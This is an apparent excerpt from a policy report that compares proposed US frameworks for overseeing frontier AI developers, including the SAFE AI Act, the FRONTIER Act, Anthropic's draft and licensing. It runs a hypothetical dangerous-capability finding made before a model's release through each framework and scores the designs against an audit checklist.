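| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Leaves stronger ones in force |

The SAFE draft is the only one of these proposals that would directly control the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a minimum of human oversight.

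A new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, which means at least four Republicans. President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join all the Democrats. A cross-party House caucus on AI safety now has more than two dozen members, but only some are Republicans.

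### An alarming result a week before release

Suppose an outside auditor finds that a new model can shut down part of an electricity grid without human help. The company plans to release the model a week later. It believes its safeguards will stop anyone from using this ability, but the auditor disagrees. The table compares what would happen under the White House Accord and three of the proposed systems if each were fully in force.

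| System | Who learns of it | Who decides | How fast | If the company disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company and its board committee | The company | No deadline | It can release the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The company, and the Commerce Secretary if the risk is imminent | The Secretary | Referral within 72 hours; an order takes effect at once | It gets a hearing after the order, and a court later |
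| Anthropic's draft | The company and the Commerce Department | A federal judge | Notice within 72 hours of the finished assessment | It argues before the judge |
| Licence before release | The company and the licensing agency | The agency | No release until the agency approves | It must persuade the agency or sue, and wait |

Under the Accord, an independent director could press the company to delay, but the auditor has no duty to tell the government. If officials found out anyway, the Commerce Department could try sending another export-control letter.

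If the verification organisation considers a catastrophe imminent, the FRONTIER Act requires it to tell the Secretary by Thursday. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on Friday, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a fresh finding. The company could not challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds.

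The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". A model that can attack a power grid and goes on sale in a week might qualify, but the company would say its safeguards make an attack unlikely. If the verification organisation agreed that the danger was not imminent, it might still have to send a supplementary report within seven days. The report could arrive on the day of the release, and the company would then have another week to reply. A company too small to need a verification organisation would have only its annual auditor, who has no duty to refer the danger.

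Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator's deadline starts only when the assessment is complete. If the evaluator needs two more weeks to finish, the company can release the model first. If the assessment is already complete, the Commerce Department could hear by Thursday and ask for an urgent ruling on Friday. Judges can act that quickly, but the judge would have to weigh two technical arguments over a weekend. Still, having a judge decide would help protect the company from an official with a political grudge.

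Of the four, only licensing keeps the model off the market during a delay. The auditor does not have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, and the agency can take the time to repeat the test. If the auditor is wrong, the company loses sales and the public waits for a useful product. A licence requirement that covered only release would still let the company use the model internally, but the SAFE draft covers internal use too.

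### How the designs score

The next table scores the five designs against the audit checklist, and its last two rows cover the main conditions for peer policing. In the table, the licensing agency has its own embedded evaluators, and the industry body has no new law behind it. The columns for private regulators and audits follow the July FRONTIER text, and in the last column firms share liability as nuclear utilities do. The scores are judgements, and a different version of a design could do better or worse.

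| Test | Licensing agency | Private regulators | Industry body | Mandatory audits | Liability and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not choose its inspector | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| The company does not pay its inspector directly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inspectors have full access, including surprise visits | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Inspectors test the product as well as the paperwork | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
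| A regulator sees the full findings | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Someone checks the inspectors | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| An outside authority can penalise a careless company | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals share the cost of a failure | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |

A licensing agency gets the most "yes" answers partly because the checklist was drawn from failures of private auditors. The checklist leaves out whether officials can hire enough experts and how much harm slow decisions cause. The insurer gets "partly" on the first test because the company cannot choose the insurer's inspector but can look for a less demanding insurer. An insurer that inspects badly loses its own money, which partly substitutes for an outside check on its inspectors.

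Congress could raise some of the low scores without changing the design. A clause letting the Under Secretary assign auditors and pay them from a common fund would turn four "no" answers into "yes". Shared liability would also give an industry body's members more reason to inspect one another. Other weaknesses would take longer to fix. For example, few people can currently test frontier models well, and developers, insurers and the government would all compete to hire them.
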